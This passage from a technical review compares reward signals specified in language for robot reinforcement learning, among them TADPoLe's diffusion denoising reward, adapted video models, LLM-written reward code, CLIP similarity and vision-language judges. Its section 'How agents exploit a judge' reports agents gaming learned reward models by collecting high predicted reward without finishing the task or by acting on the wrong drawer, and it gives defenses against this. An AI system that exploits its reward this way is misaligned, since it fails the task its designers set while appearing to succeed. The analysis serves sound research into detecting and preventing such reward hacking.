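This holds if the potential is bounded and, in tasks that end, zero in the final state. Every policy starting from the same state then gets the same total shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

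Suppose that frames beside an open drawer score 0.7 and frames of a closed drawer score 0.6. These are the long-run totals for an agent that starts beside the open drawer and either stays there or closes it on the next step:

| Behaviour | Scores added directly | Scores used as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Hover beside the open drawer | 70 | −0.7 |
| Close it, with a success signal of 2 received once | 62 | 1.3 |
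| Close it, with a success signal of 2 at every step | 260 | 199.3 |

With the one-off signal, adding the scores directly makes hovering the better choice. Using them as a potential reverses this.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment and task reward for which every policy that is best with the shaping is worse than the best policy without it. Such a reward may still work in some environments, but it isn't guaranteed to.

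TADPoLe's reward lacks the guarantee because it depends only on the frame the agent has just reached. For γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to depend only on s′, Φ would have to be the same for every state, which would make the reward constant and give the agent nothing to learn from.

A builder could instead use TADPoLe's score as the potential and subtract the previous frame's score at each step. If the code stores and reuses that score, this takes no extra runs of the diffusion network, and the random noise cancels over the episode along with the potential. The rewards for individual steps would still be noisy, because neighbouring frames differ little. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, their discounted difference has a standard deviation of about 0.21.

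This remedy needs a success signal. For kneeling, where the text reward is the only reward, every policy would have the same return, −Φ0, so the agent would have nothing to learn from.

Müller and Kudenko compared two ways of adding a learned reward to the success signal, directly and through potential-based shaping, on four Meta-World tasks and three simulated kitchen tasks. They trained the reward on a vision-language model's judgements of pairs of frames. Adding it directly helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three, including button pressing. On door and drawer opening, where the judgements were no better than guessing, agents trained with direct addition could perform worse than those trained on the success signal alone. Agents trained with potential-based shaping did slightly better than those trained on the success signal alone on both tasks.

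In another door-opening test, every judgement was deliberately wrong. This hurt early learning, but the agent still learned to open the door. The guarantee for potential-based rewards covers which policy is best but does not cover how quickly an agent finds it, so a potential-based TADPoLe might still fail to learn a task within 700,000 steps.

### The missing experiment

Luo and colleagues don't report a run on Meta-World with the diffusion reward alone. Without one, we can't tell whether "closing a window" describes the goal well enough to teach it, or whether the success signal did most of the teaching. Fu and colleagues did run this test for a CLIP-style reward. The table gives average success in percent:

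| Training reward | TADPoLe, twelve tasks | LIV or similar, ten tasks (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 50.6 | 37.0 |
| Text reward and signal | 42.2 | 28.0 |
| Text reward alone | not reported | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues ran the closest test of a diffusion reward, removing the success signal from theirs on two tasks for a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. Performance fell dramatically, though less on the door task. They attribute the smaller drop to a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, since opening the door leads to one. They had trained their model on expert recordings of these tasks, which should have made it a better guide than a general image model.

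The missing experiments would not take an unusual amount of computation. Training one agent takes about 1.4 million runs of the diffusion network, so training ten agents each on door opening and window closing would take 28 million. The simulator could still record successes for evaluation without passing them to the agent. Door opening is the most promising task to try first, because four of TADPoLe's agents must have reached their first success on it without help from the success signal.

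## Adapting the diffusion model to the robot's environment

Unfamiliar rendering may be one reason for TADPoLe's poor results on the robot arm. In the 2025 follow-up, *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, Luo and colleagues adapted a text-to-video model to the simulator before using it as a reward. The policy still learns from a sentence, but the method is no longer strictly zero-shot because it needs pictures or recordings from the robot's environment.

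### Four ways to adapt a video model

Luo and colleagues started from AnimateDiff and kept Video-TADPoLe's windowed reward. For Meta-World, they collected 175 expert videos, 25 for each of seven tasks. They then trained policies on nine tasks, only two of which, door closing and mug pushing, were among those seven. None of the videos showed the arm operating a window or a drawer.

| Method | Data from the environment | What changes |
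|---|---|---|
| Direct finetuning | 25 captioned videos per task | AnimateDiff's motion module |
| Subject customisation | about 20 still images | the image network and text encoder, but not the motion module |
| Probabilistic adaptation | the same videos | nothing in AnimateDiff; a small new model leads and AnimateDiff assists |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | the same videos | nothing in AnimateDiff; AnimateDiff leads and the small model assists |

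Subject customisation uses DreamBooth, which ties a rare word to a particular subject. The captions have the form "a photo of D robot arm", where D is the rare word, and the prompt for the policy becomes "a D robot arm closing a door". Because the images are stills, all of the adapted model's information about motion comes from its original training.

Probabilistic adaptation comes from Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Adaptation of Text-to-Video Models*, who used it to generate videos in a chosen style without changing the large model. They train a small model on the new videos. Because it is small and has seen little, it also gives high probability to many unrealistic videos. Multiplying by the large model's probability removes most of these:

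p(x | c) ∝ p_small(x | c) · p_large(x | c)^γ

The exponent γ sets the large model's weight. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-density, so the two models' predictions can be added. The sum is only approximate on noisy videos, because adding noise to the product of two distributions doesn't give the same result as adding noise to each and then multiplying them.

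Write sc and su for the small model's predictions with and without the prompt, and lc and lu for the large model's. With a guidance scale α, the combined prediction in probabilistic adaptation is

su + α·(sc + γ·lc − su)

and in the inverse version, which Luo and colleagues introduced, it is

lu + α·(lc + γ·sc − lu)

In the first formula, the small model makes the basic prediction and the large model adds a correction. The second formula swaps these roles. The small model has about 109 million parameters, and AnimateDiff has roughly 1.5 billion. The example commands that Luo and colleagues released with their code set γ to 0.1 for reward training when AnimateDiff is the large model, so the correction has a tenth of the weight of the basic prediction.

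The paper doesn't specify how the combined prediction enters the reward's two terms, and using the sum lc + γ·sc directly causes a scaling problem. At noise level 700, which the Meta-World runs use, every prediction is close to the true noise, so the sum is about 1.1 times the noise. If the code compares this sum with lu, most of the difference is 0.1·sc. The mean square of 0.1·sc is about 0.01, which is 25 times the alignment term in the invented frame from earlier sections, and it would be nearly the same for any prompt. Dividing the sum by 1 + γ fixes the scale. This scaling is worth checking in a reimplementation before copying the reward weights.

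### Robot-arm results

These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs per task. The second-to-last column gives the average across drawer opening, mug pushing, soccer and button pressing.

| Video model | Door closing | Door opening | Window closing | Window opening | Drawer closing | Other four | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 98.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 |
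| Small model only | 100 | 31.1 | 0 | 33.3 | 74.4 | 8.3 | 30.2 |
| Direct finetuning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 95.6 | 8.9 | 31.0 |
| Still images | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 8.9 | 44.0 |
| Probabilistic | 95.6 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 40.2 |
| Inverse probabilistic | 97.8 | 65.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100 | 38.4 | 68.3 |

Only the inverse method clearly beats the unadapted model. Its lead of 28.5 points is at least 2.5 standard errors, estimated cautiously from the variation between runs. The other four rows are within about one standard error of the unadapted model.

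Results on single tasks are much weaker evidence. The unadapted model's 33.3% on window closing comes from one run that always succeeded and two that never did, while all three runs of the inverse method succeeded. If the method made no difference, four successful runs out of six would be split this way by chance one time in five. The same is true of door opening and window opening. These three tasks account for 22 of the 28.5 points.

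The paper uses two formulas for the standard deviation, so its error bars can differ even when the results are the same. On window closing, it reports 33.3% ± 47.1 for the unadapted model and 33.3% ± 57.7 for probabilistic adaptation, though both describe one successful run out of three.

Repeating the experiment with AnimateLCM, a related video model designed to use less computation, gave better evidence. Success rose from 37.5% without adaptation to 65.2% with the inverse method, almost the same gain as before. Success at door opening rose from 0% to 100%. Across the two video models, the robot learned to open the door in five of six runs with the inverse method and in none of six without adaptation. Both experiments used the same small model, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is now unlikely to explain the whole gain.

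### Was the success signal included?

The paper does not specify whether these agents also received the simulator's success signal. It states that policy training follows the Video-TADPoLe set-up, which is ambiguous because the first paper used Video-TADPoLe to train only walking agents, which have no such signal. The robot-arm agents in the first paper did receive the signal, but they used the still-image reward.

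The interpretation of the 68.3% depends on the answer. On these nine tasks, the first paper's agents averaged 67.4% with the signal alone and 56.2% with the signal plus the still-image TADPoLe reward, using the same learning algorithm and number of steps.

If the 2025 agents received the signal, the best adapted reward did about as well as no text reward, and adaptation mostly stopped the text reward from hurting performance. If they didn't receive it, a text reward alone brought the arm to its goal about two thirds of the time, which would be much stronger evidence than anything in the first paper that a denoising reward can track completion of the goal. Anyone building on the study should check the training script to find out which is true before relying on the headline figure.

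Door opening is informative either way. The signal alone never taught it in ten runs, so the adapted reward must have contributed something there.

### Walking results

For walking, Luo and colleagues adapted the models with 20 recordings of the humanoid walking and 20 of the dog walking, or with still images. These are the scores under the benchmark's hand-written rewards, with standard deviations over five runs:

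| Video model | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 145.8 (48.2) | 60.2 (8.8) |
| Small model only | 2.4 (0.3) | 76.2 (29.5) |
| Direct finetuning | 111.5 (106.4) | 44.6 (44.3) |
| Still images | 174.7 (42.7) | 117.9 (49.7) |
| Probabilistic | 1.8 (0.2) | 11.3 (0.9) |
| Inverse probabilistic | 92.6 (51.1) | 88.7 (9.0) |

Adapting the model with still images nearly doubled the dog's average score, to 118. A dog that stands still can earn at most 60, so at least some of the dogs must have moved forwards, which was in doubt with the unadapted reward. The average speed across all the dogs would be about a quarter of a metre per second with perfect posture, and higher with worse posture. The inverse method raised the dog's score by less, but its gain varied much less from run to run.

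The humanoid's improvement is only about one standard error, and it is smaller than the unexplained gap between the first paper's two sets of humanoid runs. Adaptation may not be responsible for all of the dog's gain either, because the adapted models used windows of eight frames, whereas the first paper used four for the dog.

The small model's failure on the humanoid is surprising, because it was trained on recordings of exactly the behaviour it was supposed to reward. Luo and colleagues suggest that it is too small to model such complicated movement. The way it was trained may be a more basic problem for TADPoLe. Luo and colleagues trained separate models for the humanoid and the dog, each on a single behaviour with essentially one caption. An ideal denoiser trained this way would make the same predictions with and without the prompt, because the prompt adds no information when every training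 video has the same caption. Both of TADPoLe's terms would then be zero for every frame.

This would also explain why probabilistic adaptation dropped to 1.8, since that method relies mainly on the small model. The explanation fits the dog results less well, because the small model alone scored 76 there. One could test it by adding captioned recordings of other behaviours while keeping the model the same size. VIPER, an earlier method that also trains a video model on expert recordings, avoids the problem because it uses the likelihood of the frames as the reward, without subtracting anything.

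Direct finetuning should suffer at least partly from the same narrowing, and its humanoid scores varied enormously, but Luo and colleagues found it the best method for new behaviours. A policy trained with the finetuned model and the prompt "a dog jumping" learned to jump, although the recordings showed only walking. Luo and colleagues judged the jumping by eye because the benchmark has no reward for it.

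### Appearance or task knowledge?

Still images show what the robot looks like but not how it moves. Adapting AnimateDiff with them worked for the dog, which suggests that the model already represented walking well enough and that the dog's unfamiliar appearance had been the problem.

Adapting the model to the robot arm's appearance alone doesn't seem to be enough. With rewards from the model adapted on still images, the arm never learned to open a door, open a drawer or press a button. The small model's training data showed the arm both at rest and in motion, but included only seven short captions, and "window close" wasn't one of them. Combining the small model with the large one worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the reward depends on both knowledge of the environment and broad knowledge of language. Luo and colleagues think the inverse version does better because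 it relies mainly on the large model to interpret the prompt, while ordinary probabilistic adaptation relies on a small model that wasn't trained on the prompt's words.

The recordings contained no windows, so the gain on windows can't come from having seen the task. Door opening is less clear, because the recordings of door closing show the same door and start with it open, so the small model may have learned what the goal looks like. When the small model was used alone, the robot learned to open the door in one of three runs.

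Three runs per task are enough to support the claim that the inverse method beats the unadapted model, but too few to settle the argument about appearance. That argument depends on the smaller difference between still images and no adaptation, which is 4 points with a standard error of about 8. These results are compatible with a true gain of 20 points or a small loss. A useful control would run the inverse method with a small model trained on mismatched captions. If success stayed near 68%, the small model would be contributing information about appearance and movement, and whether it had learned to match captions to tasks would not matter.

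### Good videos, poor rewards

Fréchet Video Distance poorly predicted how well the reward worked when the models redrew recorded clips, and it did no better when they generated robot-arm videos from pure noise. On tasks outside the adaptation set, direct finetuning had the best (lowest) distance, 915, but its reward led to only 31.0% success. Still images gave a much worse distance, 2,316, but 44.0% success. The two probabilistic versions had nearly equal distances (1,238 and 1,250), yet their success rates differed by 28 percentage points.

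The same mismatch appeared when Luo and colleagues used the models as planners. In this setup, the model generates eight future frames from the current view and the prompt, and a separate network predicts the action that leads to the first frame. The finetuned model produced realistic videos but was only marginally better than the unadapted one, which succeeded 22.2% of the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that the finetuned model's videos may look right without showing the movement the prompt describes.

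The two probabilistic versions were about equally successful as planners but performed very differently as rewards. Luo and colleagues list this among the differences they find hard to explain. A reward model only has to compare frames that the simulator has already rendered, which may require different abilities from generating a convincing plan.

In the planning experiments, Luo and colleagues also replaced the expert recordings with ones in which the arm took an expert action only 30% of the time and a random action otherwise. The inverse method's planning success barely changed. They didn't test whether the same is true of rewards. If it were, adaptation would be much easier for a new robot, because nobody would first have to train or program an expert.

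### Later work

*Solving Robotic Tasks via Self-Adapting Improvement Loops with Internet Video Knowledge*, the same group's next project, kept the adapted models but used them for planning. It combines a small model trained on imperfect recordings with a large one, retrains the small model on the better attempts that result, and repeats. A reward-based version could do something similar by adding the policy's own successful episodes to the adaptation data. But it would need a separate way to recognise success. Otherwise, retraining would teach the model to give high rewards to whatever behaviour it had already rewarded.

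Nobody appears to have published another method that adapts a text-to-video model to a robot's environment and then uses its denoising error as the reward.

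## When to use another language-specified reward

If a builder has to collect recordings to adapt a video model, a denoising reward needs more than a sentence and a camera, and several other ways of turning a sentence into a reward become realistic alternatives. They differ in what they need before training, how much compute they use and which mistakes they can detect.

### Reward code

If the simulator's state is available, reward code written by a language model is usually the first thing to try. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to split each task into steps, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and to write a function Φ that computes progress from the state. The reward combines a bonus for success with potential-based shaping, using Φ as the potential.

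They tested the method on Meta-World and on ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot tasks. On two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The baselines stayed below 15%, including Text2Reward, which supplied the reward code in TADPoLe's comparisons. The agents also received a description of the current step as an input, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

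A language model can also write only the success signal. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 writes functions that query the simulator, such as whether the gripper is holding the right object. The agent gets a reward of 1 once the condition has held for three steps in a row. Comparing these functions with the benchmark's official success tests on 900 attempts supported their accuracy. The TADPoLe experiments on Meta-World suggest that a success signal may be enough for many of its tasks.

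Some methods search for better reward code by training an agent on each version. Eureka, the best known of these, designed rewards at the level of a human expert in 83% of 29 environments but needed many full training runs, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). Eureka revises its code using summary statistics, which can miss an awkward gait. *RDA* (2026) instead has GPT-5 look at the agent's recorded behaviour before revising the code.

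### Image–text similarity

The CLIP reward needs only a camera and one pass of an image encoder per frame. Unlike TADPoLe, it also gives the same frame the same reward every time. Given Rocamonde and colleagues' results, it makes sense to try CLIP first for a humanoid pose.

Results on robot arms are much worse. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) trained agents from scratch on 40 manipulation tasks with a language-specified reward as the only feedback. Agents trained with the CLIP-based model LIV almost never succeeded. *TeViR* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) tested RoboCLIP, which compares a video of the whole episode with the sentence describing the task. RoboCLIP failed on almost all of the paper's Meta-World tasks. In the window-closing task, the arm approached the window but didn't close it.

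### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can watch a recording and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 examples from real robots. Each model graded the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. RoboReward 8B, a much smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 graded examples, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points.

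They then used two of these models to improve a robot arm's existing policy on two tasks. The table gives success in percent over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| a person | 75 | 90 |

General models have since caught up on this benchmark. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduced the average error to 0.63 using GPT-6 Astra with no robot training. Their method counters models' tendency to score attempts as successful. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward "unfolding the shirt", it wrote code that rewarded any change between frames. Their method therefore uses one call to describe the video without seeing the instruction, and a second to compare that description with an explicit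 success criterion. Separating these steps may matter less with strong models, because GPT-5.5 also reached 0.63 with an ordinary prompt at its highest reasoning setting.

A judge of this kind can detect things that a denoising error would probably miss. In one of Memmel and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to press the enter key on a keyboard, and only a small change on a screen shows that it has succeeded. Their method, which used the smaller Gemini 3 Flash for this task, gave a successful attempt a high final score and a near miss a score close to zero. TADPoLe averages over the whole latent, so a change that small would almost disappear.

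In one training test, a robot told to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up a toy ice cream cone. With the new reward, its success rate rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. That robot started with a trained policy, which makes the job easier. When Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, rewards from GPT-5 led to at least 50% success on only 7 tasks, compared with 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 24 for their own 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained to reason about robot videos. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with the general models of late 2026.

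All three papers are about manipulation, so they are weak evidence about poses and gaits. Memmel and colleagues typically show the judge eight frames and interpolate the scores between them. For a 300-step episode, that is about one frame in 40, which is enough to show that a humanoid has moved but not how it steps. They also list precise distances as a weakness, because the assessment can use only what the description states.

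### How agents exploit a judge

In Schroeder and colleagues' failed runs with GPT-5 and Gemini, predicted progress was often high while true success was low. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows an extreme case, in which an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can also give contradictory rewards to the same recording when the instruction is paraphrased.

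A subtler problem can persist while success improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, a different group from TADPoLe's, trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. They used Robometer, a vision-language model trained to score robot videos, and compared it with the simulator's own completion signal. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened a wrong drawer instead |
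|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts, averaging 0.64 against 0.61. The starting policy's attempts averaged only 0.32 overall, because most of them achieved very little. Because both outcomes scored well above that average, training made both more common.

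Luo, Xu and colleagues turn this into a test that a builder can run before training. The builder records the starting policy, labels the attempts that act on the wrong object, and compares their average reward with that of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts have the higher average, training will probably produce more of them. The rule predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It would also work for a denoising reward, but an agent that starts from scratch rarely opens any drawer, so the builder would have to stage the clips.

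A stricter success threshold is a common precaution against false positives. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if Robometer's predicted probability exceeds 0.85, arguing that false positives push the policy in the wrong direction. But a threshold can't separate two outcomes that score almost the same.

Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer didn't help either, because the difference still ranked wrong-drawer attempts above successes. The opposite-caption reward suggested earlier for spatial relations may fail in the same way, because it also depends on the model connecting the words to the right object.

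The approach that worked was to put every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position after the attempt, re-render the frames and score those. Wrong-drawer attempts then rose from 14% to only 16%, compared with 25% under the ordinary Robometer reward. A builder could do the same with TADPoLe in simulation, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### Rewards from a generated goal video

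TeViR uses a diffusion model to generate an eight-frame example of the task from the first camera image and a sentence describing it. The agent earns reward at each step when its camera image resembles one of these frames, with more reward for matching later frames. A later frame counts only after the agent has matched the earlier ones, which discourages skipping steps. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

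Chen and colleagues' TeViR reached 96.7% success at closing a window without any reward from the simulator, while TADPoLe's agents reached 30% even with the success signal. The comparison is loose because the learning algorithms and training lengths differ. More importantly, TeViR's video model was trained on 30 expert videos of each task from each of three cameras, so the sentence describing the task mostly selects a task from the model's training data. The researchers also set the camera weights, and often the matching threshold, separately for each task. When one in eight generated frames was irrelevant or out of order, success at closing the window fell to 56.7%.

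*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need recordings of the target task. For its main experiments, it adapts CogVideoX to videos of real robots and uses the generated videos as goals for Meta-World's simulated arm. It rewards the arm for similarity to the whole video and for actions that make it more likely to reach one selected goal frame. Adding this reward to Meta-World's dense reward raised the return from 154 to 814 on shelf placing and from 398 to 822 on bin picking.

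The same paper contains a rare independent test of TADPoLe, which did worse than the other baselines on these tasks. In bin picking, the arm trained with it never touched the puck. The paper doesn't make clear whether TADPoLe's agents also received the dense reward, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The paper also calls its own method demonstration-free, which is generous because the adaptation videos show expert behaviour, though on other robots.

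Rewards based on a video's likelihood (VIPER) or on conditional entropy (Diffusion Reward) need expert video from the agent's own environment. Without a success signal, both failed on most of Chen and colleagues' tasks.

### What each option costs

TADPoLe runs the denoiser twice per frame, so two million training steps need four million passes. At about 9 milliseconds per pass, the speed of Li and colleagues' classifier on an RTX 3090, those passes would take about ten hours. The real time is probably longer, because frames arrive one at a time during training, so the graphics card can't process them in large batches.

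Memmel and colleagues report that scoring a recording with Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.035 and takes 24 seconds on average. Two million steps in 300-step episodes would produce about 6,700 recordings. Scoring them one after another would cost about $230 and take 44 hours, though running calls in parallel would take less time. Judging every frame separately would require two million calls, which would take 23 days even at one second each.

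| Reward | Needed before training | Running cost for two million steps | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | simulator state | almost nothing | anything in the state, such as how far a drawer is open |
| CLIP similarity | a camera | two million encoder passes | many poses |
| TADPoLe | a camera | four million denoiser passes | poses and, with a video model, some movement |
| Vision-language judge | access to a large model | about 6,700 calls, one per episode | completion, though sometimes of the wrong object |
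| TeViR | 30 expert videos per task and camera, and 20 hours of training | one generated video per episode, plus image comparisons | progress through an expected sequence |

The December 2025 goal-video method needs the most compute up front. Adapting CogVideoX took seven days on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. After that, the method adds little training time because it compares the agent's behaviour with the generated video only every 128 steps. A million training steps took 106 hours, compared with 102 for the dense reward alone.

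### Conditions for choosing denoising error

Denoising error is a reasonable choice for a pose with no known reward formula, once the CLIP reward, which takes less compute, has failed. The standing dog is the clearest example, since most viewers accepted TADPoLe's video and rejected CLIP's.

The denoising reward is also reasonable for a simple gait when no state-based reward is available. Video-TADPoLe scores every frame, and a humanoid trained with it learned to walk, though the evidence for the dog is doubtful.

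A third case is a robot arm with recordings of other tasks but not of the target task. TeViR's published results all depend on videos of the target task. With an adapted video model, Video-TADPoLe succeeded 68% of the time on nine tasks, seven of which were not in the recordings used to adapt the model. However, its agents may also have received the success signal.

If code can check for success, denoising error is a poor choice. Adding TADPoLe's reward to the success signal lowered average success on Meta-World. Using code that measures progress, Zhang and colleagues solved tasks that earlier language-model methods had failed to solve.

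Denoising error is also a poor reward for tasks that require grasping an object and then placing it precisely. TADPoLe's agents never succeeded at peg insertion or shelf placing. If expert videos of such a task exist, a goal-video reward is more promising.

A vision-language judge is the better option when success depends on a small visible change and the state is unavailable, as with a real robot pressing a key. If the scene contains several similar objects, the judge should first be tested on a labeled batch of the starting policy's attempts to see how it scores the ones that used the wrong object.
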